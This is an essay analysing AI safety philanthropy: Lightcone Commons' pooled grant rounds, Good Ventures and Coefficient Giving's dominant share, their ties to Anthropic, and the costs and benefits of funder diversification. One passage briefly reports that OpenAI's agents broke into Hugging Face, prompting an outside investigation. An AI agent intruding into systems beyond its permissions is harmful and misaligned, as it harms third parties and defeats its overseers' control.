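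The exit may therefore have harmed a few technical alignment groups, but it is unlikely to have harmed many. Good Ventures was looking for more technical work to fund, and the closure of a well-known laboratory would have been hard to miss in a field this small.

### Lightcone Commons

In July 2026 Lightcone launched a scheme that lets several donors fund groups together, and Moskovitz was on its first list of donors. Habryka (2026), in *Lightcone Commons*, described a grant round every three months, with $15 million to $25 million in the first. Nonprofits, companies and individuals can apply. Applications for the first round closed on 23 August, and he planned to announce recommendations by 23 October.

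Each donor starts with a budget and a priority list. The list can include projects or evaluators, who are people with their own priority lists. The first evaluators included Yudkowsky, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, Yafah Edelman of Epoch AI and Habryka. When two donors want to support the same project, they split the cost in proportion to their budgets.

Suppose one donor has $10 million and another has $5 million. Both want to give a new alignment group its first $90,000, but only the richer one wants to raise the total to $150,000. They split the $90,000 two to one, so the richer donor pays $60,000 and the other pays $30,000. The richer donor then pays the remaining $60,000 alone, so the second donor hasn't paid for anything beyond what it wanted.

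No donor can veto another donor's grants. This is the main attraction for a group that Good Ventures would not support, because Tallinn could fund it through the same round without Moskovitz's agreement. The scheme also addresses Moskovitz's complaint about his limited attention. Habryka estimated that a donor would need about 10 hours to choose which evaluators to trust, or two or three hours if the donor brought their own evaluator. Donors who wanted to pick the projects themselves would need about 50 hours.

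The arrangement gives Lightcone a good deal of influence. Its staff rate every application before the evaluators see it, and Habryka chooses any evaluators that donors don't bring themselves, though donors can ignore both. In *Introducing Lightcone Commons*, Mowshowitz hoped that more mainstream donors would use the scheme, but he worried that handing out money might distort what he and the other evaluators hear and believe. He was less worried than he used to be, because this hadn't happened to him at SFF.

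Lightcone charges a platform fee of 3 per cent on top of the grants, with discounts for large donors. A round of the planned size would bring in at most $450,000 to $750,000 before costs. Four such rounds a year could earn about as much as Lightcone now needs from donations. The fee on Moskovitz's $5 million would be up to $150,000, paid to an organisation that Good Ventures won't fund. But he would be paying for a service, and nothing in the announcement suggests that he has changed his mind about supporting the rationality community.

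The tentative donor list came to about $24.3 million:

| Donor | First-round amount |
|---|---|
| Jaan Tallinn | $10 million, if others give $10 million |
| Dustin Moskovitz | About $5 million |
| Two anonymous donors | At least $3 million and at least $2 million |
| Long-Term Future Fund | About $2 million |
| ARM Fund, an AI risk fund that Lightcone hosts | About $2 million |
| Two smaller donors | About $300,000 together |

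If each donor gave the listed amount, the concentration index would be about 0.25, the same as if four funders gave equal amounts. That is less concentrated than the field as a whole, at about 0.33. But donors could withdraw at any time before they locked in their final amounts. After that, the only penalty for failing to pay was a ban from future rounds, though Lightcone would try to find another donor for the affected groups.

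The round also depends on Moskovitz for more than his 21 per cent share. Without him, the other donors on the list would provide about $9.3 million, slightly too little to release Tallinn's $10 million. The two anonymous donors might close that gap by giving more than their minimum. If they didn't, and Tallinn held to his condition, losing Moskovitz's $5 million would shrink the round by $15 million.

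## Does a dominant funder shape what young groups study and say?

Coefficient Giving strongly influences which young alignment groups exist, because it decides on most of their early funding and recruits some of the founders itself. It probably also influences what applicants propose to study, though nobody seems to have measured this. It is much harder to tell whether grantees hold back criticism to protect their funding, since people who do this rarely say so.

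### Which groups get started

The best evidence on selection would be a list of the founders the adviser turned down and what they did next. If many of them found money elsewhere and did good work, the field would probably also be losing good groups that the adviser turned down and no one else funded. There seems to be no such public list.

Much of the selection is clearly deliberate, though. In Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), Alexander Berger wrote that for many of its best grants, staff first had to recruit a founder or, in effect, incubate an organisation. This takes far more staff time per dollar at first than giving more to an existing grantee, but he thought it could produce better results later. He expected some teams to spend 2026 seeding groups that could grow substantially in 2027 and 2028. Founders with ideas the staff haven't thought of have to compete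 for the same limited staff time.

Berger wanted to avoid the "strategic funder" trap, in which a funder thinks it has all the answers and treats grantees almost like subcontractors. His remedy was curiosity and humility, but a founder who is refused a grant has no way to check whether the funder showed either.

Good Ventures' own preferences also leave some groups out. In October 2025 Coefficient Giving, which advises Good Ventures, told prospective donors that it could typically offer them AI safety grants two to five times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal grants, partly because Good Ventures had passed up some outstanding opportunities. Coefficient Giving was trying to attract donors and showed no calculation, but even the lower figure would mean that Good Ventures was turning down some work that its adviser thought much better than its marginal grants.

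### The slow year for technical grants

The best-documented mistake came in 2024, when the adviser committed too little to technical research, as Berger later admitted. The total was $46 million by Coefficient Giving's latest count. Roughly $25 million of that paid for benchmarks, which are standard tests of what AI systems can do, and about $21 million went to all other technical research, including alignment.

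Staffing was part of the problem. Ajeya Cotra, who had managed these grants, moved to tracking AI progress. Open Philanthropy tried and failed to hire a senior outsider with extensive technical experience, so Peter Favaloro took over the portfolio late in the year. The team had been trying to grow for some time, and an earlier hiring post, *New roles on my team*, had added three technical safety roles to a recruitment round of more than 20.

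The rest was a misjudgement. Earlier technical grants had disappointed the staff, and Berger thought the staff were too slow to change their minds as better AI models made technical research more useful. With capable enough models, researchers can test predictions about dangerous behaviour that they could previously only argue about.

In 2025, after the adviser changed its mind, technical giving rose by $111 million to $157 million, across more than 200 grants. No other funder could have made up that difference in 2024, when SFF gave $41 million to the entire field. The far smaller AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund was already making some technical grants independently, and the adviser later said it was glad of this.

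The damage from such a mistake depends on the funder's share. Suppose a funder supplies a share *s* of what a subject should receive, but gives only a fraction *g* of the right amount, while everyone else judges correctly:

share of the subject's money lost = s × (1 − g)

If the 2025 level was also right for 2024, *g* was 46 ÷ 157, or 0.29, which is a shortfall of 0.71. If the funder's share is 72 per cent, which was the adviser's share of all AI safety giving in 2025, the field loses 0.72 × 0.71, or 51 per cent, of its money. If the funder supplied only a quarter of the money, the field would lose 18 per cent from the same mistake.

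The real loss was probably smaller, because the 2025 figure includes some catching up and there may have been fewer good projects in 2024. But the formula doesn't account for how long a mistake lasts. Funders judge whether a subject is promising partly by the results of projects, and unfunded projects produce none. A dominant funder's pessimism about a subject can therefore persist, because few groups outside its portfolio can prove it wrong.

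Eliezer Yudkowsky made a much broader charge in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* (2025). He believed that Open Philanthropy and many effective altruists had poor estimates of when advanced AI would arrive and how likely it was to end in ruin, and that these beliefs were "in control". He asked readers to check this before he built a longer argument on it.

Berger's letter gives the charge some support. He wrote that people who expected advanced AI soon had made much more accurate predictions than he had, and that each year he had half expected progress to slow. But he spent most of his time at Open Philanthropy on global health, so we can't infer much about the AI staff's expectations from his. His co-founder Holden Karnofsky wrote in 2016 that there was at least a 10 per cent chance of transformative AI within 20 years. Open Philanthropy may well have expected advanced AI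 too late, but still earlier than nearly every other foundation did.

### Which topics applicants choose

Researchers could look for this influence by asking grantees what they would study with unrestricted money and comparing the answers with their proposals. The rise in technical grants after the 2025 call isn't enough to show that the funder changed what groups study, because many applicants may have wanted to do that work anyway.

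The most useful public dispute is about right-of-centre AI policy. In *lukeprog's Quick takes* (lukeprog, 2024), posted on 14 November 2024, Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy's AI governance team tried to correct what he saw as misconceptions about its grants. Oliver Habryka replied that Good Ventures' limited willingness to fund such work gave founders a large incentive to avoid it. Muehlhauser disagreed, saying that millions of dollars, maybe tens of millions, were available, and that his team had searched for years but found only a few opportunities that met its standard. Habryka thought the team didn't meet most of the people who could do the work.

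Both explanations fit the shortage. If founders expect a refusal, they don't apply, and the funder sees too few good applicants. Yearly counts of people who applied to do this work would help, but none seem to be public.

The two men also disagreed about how much money lay outside Good Ventures' limits. Habryka said Good Ventures provided at least 95 per cent of the giving that Open Philanthropy influenced, and Muehlhauser said this was untrue, particularly for his own team. Berger's later figure of about 15 per cent from other donors in 2024 supports Muehlhauser. But Habryka wanted to count only money that wouldn't have moved without Open Philanthropy, and Berger's figure isn't restricted in that way.

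Technical founders may face a similar problem if their work is close to an area Good Ventures has dropped, because it did not name those areas. A participant in Muehlhauser's thread had no objection to a donor declining work that conflicted with its values. But he argued that such an important funder should be open about it, because people deciding whether to start a group need to know if their largest potential funder will consider them. If the limits are vague, a cautious founder may drop ideas that Good Ventures would have funded.

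Habryka suspected that the donor's preferences also influence the adviser's judgement. Staff have to stay in agreement with Good Ventures, and repeated disagreements strain the relationship. He therefore expected their estimates of a grant's value to be least reliable where Good Ventures had strong opinions connected to its reputation. Muehlhauser didn't address this directly, but he said the AI staff often disagreed about which grants to recommend. However, people can argue freely with colleagues and still be careful about what they send to the donor.

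### What grantees avoid saying

There seems to be no anonymous survey of grantees on this question, and no clear case of a group losing a grant because it criticised the funder. Either would be a good test of the funder's influence.

Muehlhauser gives the funder's side in his post. He called it "fine and normal" for grantees to disagree with Open Philanthropy, and said it had funded hundreds of people who disagreed with fundamental premises of its work on catastrophic risks, including some who doubted that AI posed risks on that scale. He also said that several grantees regularly criticised leading AI companies in their official communications, though he thought this happened too rarely. He later shared a list of examples that a colleague had collected, but withdrew two people from it because they were journalists at a publication that Open Philanthropy had never funded. He had presented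 the list as a convenience sample, so it can't be used to estimate how common such criticism is.

Habryka replied the same day. He agreed that Open Philanthropy was happy to work with its critics, but guessed in a footnote that this was much less true of Good Ventures. He thought that public criticism of Good Ventures or Moskovitz could greatly affect whether a grant went through, while criticism of Open Philanthropy mattered much less. Muehlhauser answered some of his other points on 19 November, but not this one.

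Muehlhauser was mostly defending grantees' freedom to criticise AI companies and the adviser, while Habryka was worried about their freedom to criticise the donor. Muehlhauser's examples can't refute that worry, but Habryka gave no examples to support it.

Habryka's own organisation, Lightcone, is a poor test case because Moskovitz had other reasons to stop funding the rationality community. A commenter on TimothyTelleenLawton's podcast post, who admitted to knowing very little about the background, thought that Moskovitz objected morally to some of the community's views and that Habryka was mistaking this for concern about reputation. If so, a group might risk its funding more by associating with certain people than by criticising Moskovitz.

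A later event counts against the strongest version of Habryka's claim. In 2026 Moskovitz appeared on the tentative donor list for Lightcone Commons, the grant scheme Habryka runs, with about $5 million. He had evidently not ruled out working with a persistent public critic, though a donor using a service is in a very different position from a young group asking for its first grant.

The other event was a March 2026 article in Transformer, *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* In it, Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, a group that campaigns to pause AI development, said Coefficient Giving didn't fund her organisation "because they serve Anthropic's interests". The article also disclosed that Coefficient Giving was Transformer's primary funder. So at least one heavily dependent grantee was willing to publish an attack on its funder, although journalists have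 a professional reason to do so that alignment researchers may lack.

Most of the critics who give their names have little funding to lose by speaking. Open Philanthropy had already stopped funding Lightcone, Coefficient Giving had turned down the founder of Coordinal Research, and it wasn't funding Elmore's group either. This pattern would appear if grantees were afraid to speak, but also if most of them were reasonably happy with their funder.

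### The funder's ties to Anthropic

Some young groups assess the safety of AI companies, including Anthropic. Moskovitz invested in Anthropic's $124 million funding round in 2021. Forbes India reported that the couple moved their stake into a non-profit vehicle in early 2025, and that it was worth an estimated $500 million in mid-November of that year. Neither the couple nor their foundation owns a stake in OpenAI.

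Karnofsky is also married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and once shared a home with her brother Dario, the chief executive. Mathews and Goldman (2025), in *Anthropic hired president Daniela Amodei’s husband to work on the company’s AI*, reported that he joined the company in January 2025. He works on its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how Anthropic manages the risks of powerful models. Before joining Anthropic, he had left Open Philanthropy and spent time at the Carnegie Endowment, according to the Berkman Klein Center's *Holden Karnofsky*.

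These ties matter because an evaluator must convince outsiders that it is impartial. Suppose a new group gets nearly all its money from Good Ventures on Coefficient Giving's recommendation. If the group praises Anthropic, a sceptic can point out that the donors' non-profit vehicle owns part of the company. The sceptic can also say that any criticism the group makes of OpenAI helps Anthropic, its rival.

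Redwood could face the second accusation. OpenAI brought Redwood in after its own agents broke into the developer platform Hugging Face in July 2026. Redwood's chief scientist, Ryan Greenblatt, spent six days on OpenAI's premises with two researchers from METR, according to The Next Web's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant*. There is no sign that Redwood's funding affected the findings. METR's involvement also helps, because METR doesn't list Coefficient Giving among its funders.

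Anthropic may soon need more evaluators of this kind. The version of its policy announced in February 2026 recommends that independent bodies review the safety claims of major AI companies. Transformer reports that Karnofsky led the work on this version and that the reviewing bodies must have no financial interest in Anthropic. Depending on how Anthropic interprets this condition, a group that owns no shares might meet it even if the group's main donors hold Anthropic shares through a charity.

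Tuna responds that the transfer lets the couple put any significant return back into philanthropy and should "dispel any perception of conflict of interest". Berger told Smith, "We're definitely not the Anthropic Foundation", and said Coefficient Giving didn't have the same personal stakes as others in the hostility between Anthropic and OpenAI.

The transfer removes most of the concern about personal profit. The charity would still have more to give away if Anthropic did well, but the sum is modest for these donors. The stake was equal to about 2 per cent of the more than $21 billion that Moskovitz and Good Ventures held. If a damning evaluation cut Anthropic's value by a tenth, the vehicle would lose $50 million, less than a tenth of what the couple gave away in fiscal 2025. That seems a weak motive for protecting the company, even if the stake has grown since.

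Friendships and shared beliefs are a more plausible source of bias. Coefficient Giving's *Conflict of Interest Policy* requires grant investigators to disclose family, close friends, former employers, mentors and financial interests that might overlap with their grants. The funder's legal team can recommend an independent reviewer or require the investigator to step aside. Staff can't trade shares in companies on a restricted list.

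*Who Funds the Watchdogs* overlooks the disclosure policy when it claims that no mechanism exists to prevent Karnofsky's job from influencing grants. An investigator who was close to him would presumably have to disclose the relationship. But the policy's public summary covers only the adviser's team members and doesn't mention donors' holdings. The policy also can't do much about a belief that most of the staff share, such as the view that Anthropic is more careful than its rivals.

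The essay found no evidence that Karnofsky's job had directly influenced grant decisions. Elmore's accusation isn't evidence of this either, since Coefficient Giving's staff might refuse to fund PauseAI US because they think its approach is wrong. Comparing how evaluators with and without such donors rate Anthropic would be more informative.

SaferAI, which scores AI companies on their safety practices, has a similar conflict. Its primary funder is Jaan Tallinn, who led the 2021 Anthropic funding round in which Moskovitz invested, according to the essay. SaferAI consistently ranks Anthropic first but has lowered its score from 2.2 to about 1.7 out of 5. So an investor's money doesn't guarantee a favorable assessment, though the score alone can't show whether Anthropic deserves first place.

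Muehlhauser wrote in 2024 that some organisations may prefer funders without Open Philanthropy's past or present connections to AI companies. That preference seems sensible for a group that assesses Anthropic, even if Open Philanthropy never interferes with its work.

### What a single expert funder does well

Open Philanthropy began funding AI safety in 2015, when few other philanthropists took the subject seriously. The field was short of people and clear strategies, so Open Philanthropy mostly paid for training programmes and early research centres and gave them plenty of freedom to explore.

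The best example is MATS, a research training programme that a donor who wanted results within a year or two would probably have given up on. In 2019 Open Philanthropy made a first grant of $250,000 to its predecessor, then a side project by students connected to a Stanford research initiative. The first MATS cohort had five fellows and no permanent full-time staff. The programme now takes around 100 people in each cohort and reports that over 80 per cent of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security.

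A single expert team can also apply the same standards to every applicant. Its investigators see hundreds of proposals, make predictions about the grants they approve, and track how these turn out. The benchmark grants show how useful a coordinated programme can be. The US and UK governments, OpenAI and Anthropic already use some of the resulting tests to measure whether AI could help someone carry out a cyberattack or create a pandemic. Small funders working separately might have paid for tests that nobody could compare.

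These examples come from the adviser, which has little reason to publicise early bets that failed. Many donors could easily have afforded $250,000 in 2019. MATS needed one committed funder with the expertise to see its promise, but not necessarily a dominant one. Dominance helps more with setting common standards, but it also left applicants with few other funders to turn to when the adviser applied the wrong standard to technical research in 2024.

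## Would having more funders protect a young group?

Having more funders would make a young group much less likely to lose all its money at once, unless they all left for the same reason. It would do less to prevent partial losses, and adding a few small donors to one dominant funder would barely help. Having several funders can also make a group more credible and give it another chance when one of them misjudges its work. But dealing with them takes up founders' time, and in 2025 there was too little money from other funders to protect every group this way.

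### How much safer is a group with four funders?

Suppose that any funder has a 10 per cent chance of leaving in a given year. The figure is only for illustration, since nobody seems to have published the rate at which funders drop alignment groups. A group with one funder then has this chance of losing everything within three years:

1 − 0.9³ = 27.1%

Another group gets a quarter of its income from each of four funders, who decide independently. It loses everything in a year only if all four leave, and at least half if two or more do:

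P(all four leave) = 0.1⁴ = 0.01%

P(two or more leave) = 1 − 0.9⁴ − (4 × 0.1 × 0.9³) = 5.2%

In practice, a common shock such as a fall in AI company valuations could cut several funders' giving at once. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance each year of a shock that makes all four leave. Each funder's total risk is still 10 per cent, so the chance *q* that it leaves for its own reasons in a year without a shock must satisfy:

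1 − 0.95 × (1 − q) = 0.10, which gives q = 5.3%

The two risks for the group become:

P(all four leave) = 0.05 + 0.95 × q⁴ = 5.0%

P(two or more leave) = 0.05 + 0.95 × [1 − (1 − q)⁴ − 4q(1 − q)³] = 6.5%

The chance of losing all funding is now 500 times higher, and almost all of that chance comes from the shock. It is still only half the risk the group with one funder faces. But adding a fifth or tenth funder exposed to the same shock would hardly reduce it further.

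| Funders | Chance of losing everything in a year | Chance of losing at least half | Chance of losing at least one funder |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| One that gives 80% and two that give 10% each | 0.1% | 10% | 27% |
| Four equal funders | 0.01% | 5.2% | 34% |
| Four equal funders with a 5% common shock | 5.0% | 6.5% | 23% |

A long list of funders can make a group look safer than it is, as with the group that gets 80 per cent of its income from one funder. If one funder supplies more than half of a group's income, the chance of losing at least half of that income equals the chance that this funder leaves.

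The average loss in every row is 10 per cent of income a year. More funders make disasters rarer and small losses more common. For the six-person group in the earlier example, which spends $1.5 million a year, losing one of four equal funders would cost $375,000, or about one and a half people's share of the budget. The group would probably survive that, but such a loss would happen roughly one year in three if the funders were independent.

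The group also has to replace the funders it loses. If it never did, it would have a 30 per cent chance of losing at least half its income within three years, slightly more than the single-funder group's chance of losing everything. Its chance of losing everything would be about 0.5 per cent. So the extra funders mostly give the director time to replace one that leaves, while the other three keep paying. That time can still run out, since a second funder may also leave, and Lightcone lost two of its three largest funders within about two years.

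### Credibility, second opinions and less strain on the main donor

Some groups need several funders to be believed, as Coefficient Giving argued to prospective donors in October 2025. It said money is less interchangeable in policy work than in delivering services, because a policy group's funders affect its influence. Right-of-centre groups benefit from identifiably right-of-centre funders, and groups working on European policy benefit from European ones. A technical group that publishes experiments anyone can repeat probably has less need of several funders to be believed, unless it also assesses AI companies.

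Longview's Emerging Challenges Fund collected $1.5 million from 2,171 donors in 2025 and made six grants. Longview considers credibility when it chooses grants, including whether a project would benefit from diverse funding, since support from many individuals can help a group show that it is independent of major funders and industry. Grantees often meet this criterion, but not always.

The fund's donors gave about $690 each on average, so losing any one of them would hardly matter to a grantee. But Longview's staff choose the grants for all 2,171 donors, so if the staff changed their minds about a grantee, it would lose all of that support at once.

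Extra funders also help when one of them is wrong. If a funder approves a good proposal 30 per cent of the time, a founder who applies to four such funders has a 76 per cent chance of at least one approval, provided they judge independently. In a field this small, they probably don't, because funders who read the same research and ask the same experts for advice tend to make the same mistakes. The independence of a group's funders therefore matters more than their number. Coefficient Giving has welcomed the independence of Longview and the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, which advise donors separately from it.

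More donors might even make the main one less likely to leave, as Alexander Berger argued after the 2024 exits, because being the main funder would then take less of its time and energy. If this cut Good Ventures' yearly chance of leaving from 10 to 5 per cent, the three-year risk for a group that depended on it would fall from 27 to 14 per cent. This would help even if the new donors gave too little to replace Good Ventures. But there is no evidence of how large the effect is, and a donor who dislikes a group's work may leave regardless.

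### Are outside donations worth two to five times as much?

In an October 2025 appeal, Coefficient Giving estimated that it could typically offer outside donors opportunities two to five times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal AI safety grants, the last and least valuable it makes. It gave four reasons: Good Ventures declines some outstanding opportunities, some groups need a wider range of funders, other donors can correct Coefficient Giving's blind spots, and the field has too little money for the size of the risks.

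Many of Coefficient Giving's top grantees want only a minority of their money to come from any single source. If a group won't take more than about half of its income from Good Ventures, each extra dollar from another funder lets it accept roughly one more from Good Ventures, which creates an implicit match. Coefficient Giving has also occasionally offered formal one-to-one matches.

A match doesn't automatically double the value of a donation, because Good Ventures would otherwise have spent its dollar on something else. Let *k* be the value of a dollar given to this group, with the value of a dollar in Good Ventures' marginal grants set at 1. The outside donor's dollar adds *k*. The matched dollar adds only *k* − 1, because it moves from a grant worth 1 to a grant worth *k*:

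value of the outside dollar = k + (k − 1) = 2k − 1

If *k* is 1, the match adds nothing. For the range to be two to five, *k* would have to be between 1.5 and 3, though Coefficient Giving may have arrived at that range another way.

Coefficient Giving produced the estimate itself. Its staff recommend the grants on both sides of the comparison and judge how cost-effective they are, and no outsider seems to have checked the result. The claim doesn't make Good Ventures, Coefficient Giving's largest partner, look good, which is slightly reassuring, but it is still a sales pitch. The true figure may also have changed since, because both Good Ventures and other donors have been increasing their giving.

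Even if the estimate is right, it measures how much good a donor can do, not how safe the recipient is. A donor who supports a group that Good Ventures won't fund may become that group's only funder, which adds a donor to the field but leaves the group dependent on a single one.

A strict limit on the main funder's share can also make the loss of a smaller donor worse. Suppose the six-person group has a limit of half and gets $750,000 from Good Ventures and $250,000 from each of three other donors. If one of the three leaves, the group still has $1.25 million, but Good Ventures now supplies 60 per cent of it. To meet the limit, the group would have to turn down $250,000 from Good Ventures, leaving it with $1 million. A sensible director would probably suspend the rule for a year.

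### What researchers have found about ordinary charities

Researchers have studied nonprofits' income for decades, mostly using US tax returns. They disagree about whether a wider mix of sources makes income more stable, and there is some evidence that nonprofits with a narrower mix grow faster.

The best-known evidence for a wider mix of funding is Carroll and Stater's *Revenue Diversification in Nonprofit Organizations* (2009). They found that nonprofits could make their revenue less volatile by diversifying, particularly by relying more equally on earned income, investments and contributions. The study used records of almost 300,000 organisations from 1991 to 2003, according to Stanford Social Innovation Review's *Put at Least One Egg in Another Basket*. Size mattered more than diversification, because larger nonprofits had more flexibility.

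To measure volatility, Carroll and Stater predicted each organisation's revenue from its past pattern and calculated how far the actual figure was from the prediction, as a percentage. Chikoto, Ling and Neely (2016), in *The Adoption and Use of the Hirschman–Herfindahl Index in Nonprofit Research*, used the same approach for 103,701 nonprofits, with tax data from 1998 to 2003. They wanted to know whether the answer depended on how finely researchers divided up revenue, so they tried 3, 4, 7 and 13 types. They converted the concentration index *H* into a diversification score:

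D = (1 − H) ÷ (1 − 1/n)

Here *n* is the number of revenue types. An organisation with one type of revenue scores 0, and one with equal amounts of every type scores 1.

In the full sample, they found no significant link between this score and volatility, however they divided the revenue. When they used 13 revenue types, they also found no significant link among nonprofits with several kinds of donated income and little variety in their other income. Among nonprofits whose variety was mostly in earned or investment income, more diversification went with *higher* volatility. This substantially challenges the earlier result, though the 2016 paper tested volatility in only one year.

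The results for growth were clearer. Among the donation-dependent nonprofits, moving from a score of 0 to 1 was associated with about 16 percentage points less revenue growth over five years, compared with about 7 points less in the full sample. Few organisations would change that much. A donation-dependent group that went from one type of income to two equal types would score 0.54, which corresponds to about 9 points less growth. For comparison, the median nonprofit in the full sample grew by 25 per cent in five years. But the full-sample model explained only about 3 per cent of the variation in growth.

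*Building Nonprofit Financial Capacity* (Chikoto and Neely, 2014), an earlier paper by two of the same researchers, used tax data from the same period and also found that nonprofits with more concentrated revenue grew faster.

Under portfolio theory, spreading income over more sources should make it steadier but reduce the expected total. *The Impact of Revenue Diversification on Expected Revenue and Volatility* found that nonprofits shouldn't assume this trade-off. ChiaKo Hung and Mark Hager combined the available studies in a 2019 meta-analysis. They wrote in Nonprofit Quarterly's *Is Diversification of Revenue Good for Nonprofit Financial Health* that diversification sometimes helped, sometimes made no difference and sometimes did harm. The studies covered different kinds of nonprofits and defined financial health in different ways, from revenue growth to survival.

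Newer work suggests the benefit depends on circumstances. Choi (2025), in *How Does Nonprofit Revenue Diversification Affect Revenue Volatility*, followed US nonprofits from 2004 to 2012, which included the 2008 financial crisis. Diversification made revenue steadier in normal conditions, but the effect weakened in the recession, when several kinds of income fell together. Arts and public-benefit groups, which rely more on private donations, lost the benefit entirely, and diversification made their income less stable afterwards. *Revenue composition and financial health of nonprofit humanitarian and emergency health services* found that diversification harmed the finances of 11,335 emergency nonprofits between 2003 and 2020.

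### Why might concentrated groups grow faster?

A group that relies on one kind of funding can become very good at raising it. William Foster of the Bridgespan Group, a consultancy for nonprofits, told Stanford Social Innovation Review that organisations grew by finding a source that suited them and specialising in it. By his figures, 90 per cent of organisations that reach $50 million get 90 per cent of their money from a single source, such as government. He agreed that relying entirely on one source was a bad idea, but thought the first 5 or 10 per cent from elsewhere made the most difference.

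That evidence is weaker than it sounds, because it leaves out organisations that relied on one source and failed to grow. A very large grant also makes a group bigger and its funding more concentrated, so the growth may cause the concentration. Chikoto and colleagues partly avoided this problem by measuring diversification in 1998 and growth over the next five years.

However, they needed five years of data for every organisation and removed tax returns that marked a termination. A nonprofit that lost its only funder in 1999 and closed would therefore not be in their sample. This is a serious gap for a young alignment group, which most needs to avoid closure. Concentrated funding may well go with faster growth among the survivors and still make a group less likely to survive.

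### How much of this applies to alignment groups?

Most of these studies count types of revenue, but alignment groups usually worry about the number of donors. Even in the 13-type version, a group funded entirely by Good Ventures and a group funded equally by twenty private foundations would both score 0, since all their money would be direct public support. The studies therefore can't show whether the second group is safer.

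The Bridgespan Group also distinguishes between categories of funding and individual funders. In *How Small and Midsize US Nonprofits Get Their Funding*, Kelley, Senbet and colleagues (2025) looked at 175 civil rights, environmental and youth organisations and found that 74 per cent got at least half their revenue from one category. The researchers recommend concentrating on one or two categories, but they note that organisations often look for many funders within their main category. Those that rely on foundations, for example, work hard to attract a wide range of philanthropists. An alignment group that lives on grants could therefore follow this advice and still want four grantmakers instead of one.

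A group's age also affects whether it can find other sources of money. *Beyond Donations* (2023), a paper on nonprofit start-ups, notes that a new organisation may be unable to get the mix of revenue that an established one has, but that relying too long on its start-up money may be dangerous. METR's contract with the European AI Office and Apollo's investors came after each group had results to show, so a founder with none can't raise money the same way in the first year.

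Choi's findings about recessions probably apply best here, since they concern what happens when sources of income fall at the same time. Most of the other research gives little reason to expect a second philanthropist to slow an alignment group's growth. It gives more reason to doubt that the group should start a training business or seek government contracts just to add another type of income.

### What do extra funders cost a founder?

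A full Coefficient Giving investigation takes an applicant 20 hours. At that rate, four successful applications would take 80 hours, or two working weeks. If only one in four succeeded, the founder would need to make 16 applications, which would take eight weeks. That is a lot for a group of six, especially if the founder also leads the research. Some funders ask for much less, but the group would also have to handle reports and renewals.

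Each funder may also want different work. A group with four restricted grants can't necessarily use money left over from one project to cover a shortfall in another. Nonprofit Quarterly gives the example of a government grant that doesn't cover the full cost of a service, so the organisation has to make up the difference from its unrestricted money. Hager and Hung think several funders can give a nonprofit more autonomy, but they call it an open question "whether many masters is better than one master". An alignment group would probably be better off with four small general-support grants than with one large restricted grant, though a single large general-support grant might be better than four small project grants.

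Another possible drawback is that donors give less when they think someone else is already paying. Researchers call this crowd-out and have mostly studied it in charities with government contracts. It could also happen between philanthropists and may help explain why Redwood recorded so few donations in 2024. A founder might therefore spend months recruiting a second funder only to see the first reduce its grant.

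Having more funders also makes it easier for a harmful project to get money. If each of four independent funders has a 10 per cent chance of mistakenly supporting a project that does more harm than good, there is a 34 per cent chance that at least one will. A participant in the discussion of Good Ventures' 2024 exits saw this as a drawback of a decentralised field. They thought FTX had quickly funded projects that looked bad and damaged the reputation of people who had not chosen them.

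This is a reasonable worry about some alignment work, such as research that might also make dangerous AI systems more capable. But a single funder is a good safeguard only if it judges the harm correctly. It will also block useful projects that it wrongly thinks are harmful. Funders could keep some of the protection by warning one another about serious risks, even if no single funder supplies most of the money.

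### Is there enough other money?

Even a founder who accepts these drawbacks may struggle to find other funders. A contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum explained why, using 2023 figures. Open Philanthropy gave $691 million across all causes, about 89 per cent of the giving counted. If groups received money only from the funders in that count, Open Philanthropy's average share of their funding, weighted by budget, was also 89 per cent. One group could reduce that share by raising more from the other funders, but this would leave less of their money for other groups.

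The contributor thought that groups spending less than about $500,000 a year could have several funders, because they hardly affect the average, but that this was basically impossible for groups spending more than $5 million. Small donors couldn't change this much. The contributor estimated that if a tenth of the movement's roughly 10,000 members took well-paid jobs to donate, they might give $25 million to $50 million a year, which is 4 to 7 per cent of what Open Philanthropy gave in 2023. The contributor concluded that most groups should accept their dependence for now, while the movement looked for more large donors.

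The arithmetic is right about the field as a whole, but individual groups can be exceptions. A group can raise money from outside the field, as METR did from foundations with little previous connection to AI safety. Small donors could also make a big difference to one young group, because $1.5 million is only 3 to 6 per cent of the contributor's estimate. But groups can't all do this at once.

The argument is strongest against a group that refuses money in order to look less dependent. Suppose the six-person group can raise only $200,000 a year from other donors. If it took no more than half of its income from its main funder, it would have $400,000 a year, enough for 1.6 people. That would pay for 4.8 person-years of work over three years. If it took the full $1.5 million from a funder with a 10 per cent yearly chance of leaving, it could expect 14.6 person-years, even if any departure came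 at the start of a year:

6 × (0.9 + 0.9² + 0.9³) = 14.6

It makes sense for most young groups to take the large grant and look for other funders afterwards. A group that assesses AI companies might still choose a smaller budget if nobody would trust its findings after it took the grant.

The same calculation can be done for the whole field. In 2025, funders other than Coefficient Giving gave about $157 million to AI safety. If every group had limited Coefficient Giving to half of its income, the groups together could have accepted only $157 million from Coefficient Giving. The other $252 million it gave, or 45 per cent of the field's money that year, would have gone unspent. If funders give what they expect to in 2026, the same limit would leave $148 million unspent, or 8 per cent. Limiting every group's dependence would then leave a much smaller share unspent than in 2025, but this assumes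 that the new money arrives and wouldn't disappear at the same time as Good Ventures' money.

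## Is the new money of 2025 and 2026 independent of the old?

The new money is only partly independent of the old. Donors other than Good Ventures gave more than twice as much through Coefficient Giving in 2025 as in 2024, but groups seeking that money still had to convince the same staff. Anthropic's founders and employees have promised far larger sums, whose value depends on that one company's share price. Anthropic was publicly listed at the start of December 2026 and OpenAI was not. There seems to be no public record of an alignment group receiving money from Anthropic's listing.

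### Whose money is it?

Coefficient Giving directed over $1 billion across all causes in 2025. Donors other than Good Ventures supplied over $200 million of this, or about 20 per cent, up from about 15 per cent in 2024. Total giving grew by more than half, or roughly $330 million, and Good Ventures supplied all but about $100 million of the increase. Coefficient Giving's team for working with donors grew from 2 people to 10 over the year, so the share from other donors may keep rising, but Good Ventures is also eager to give faster.

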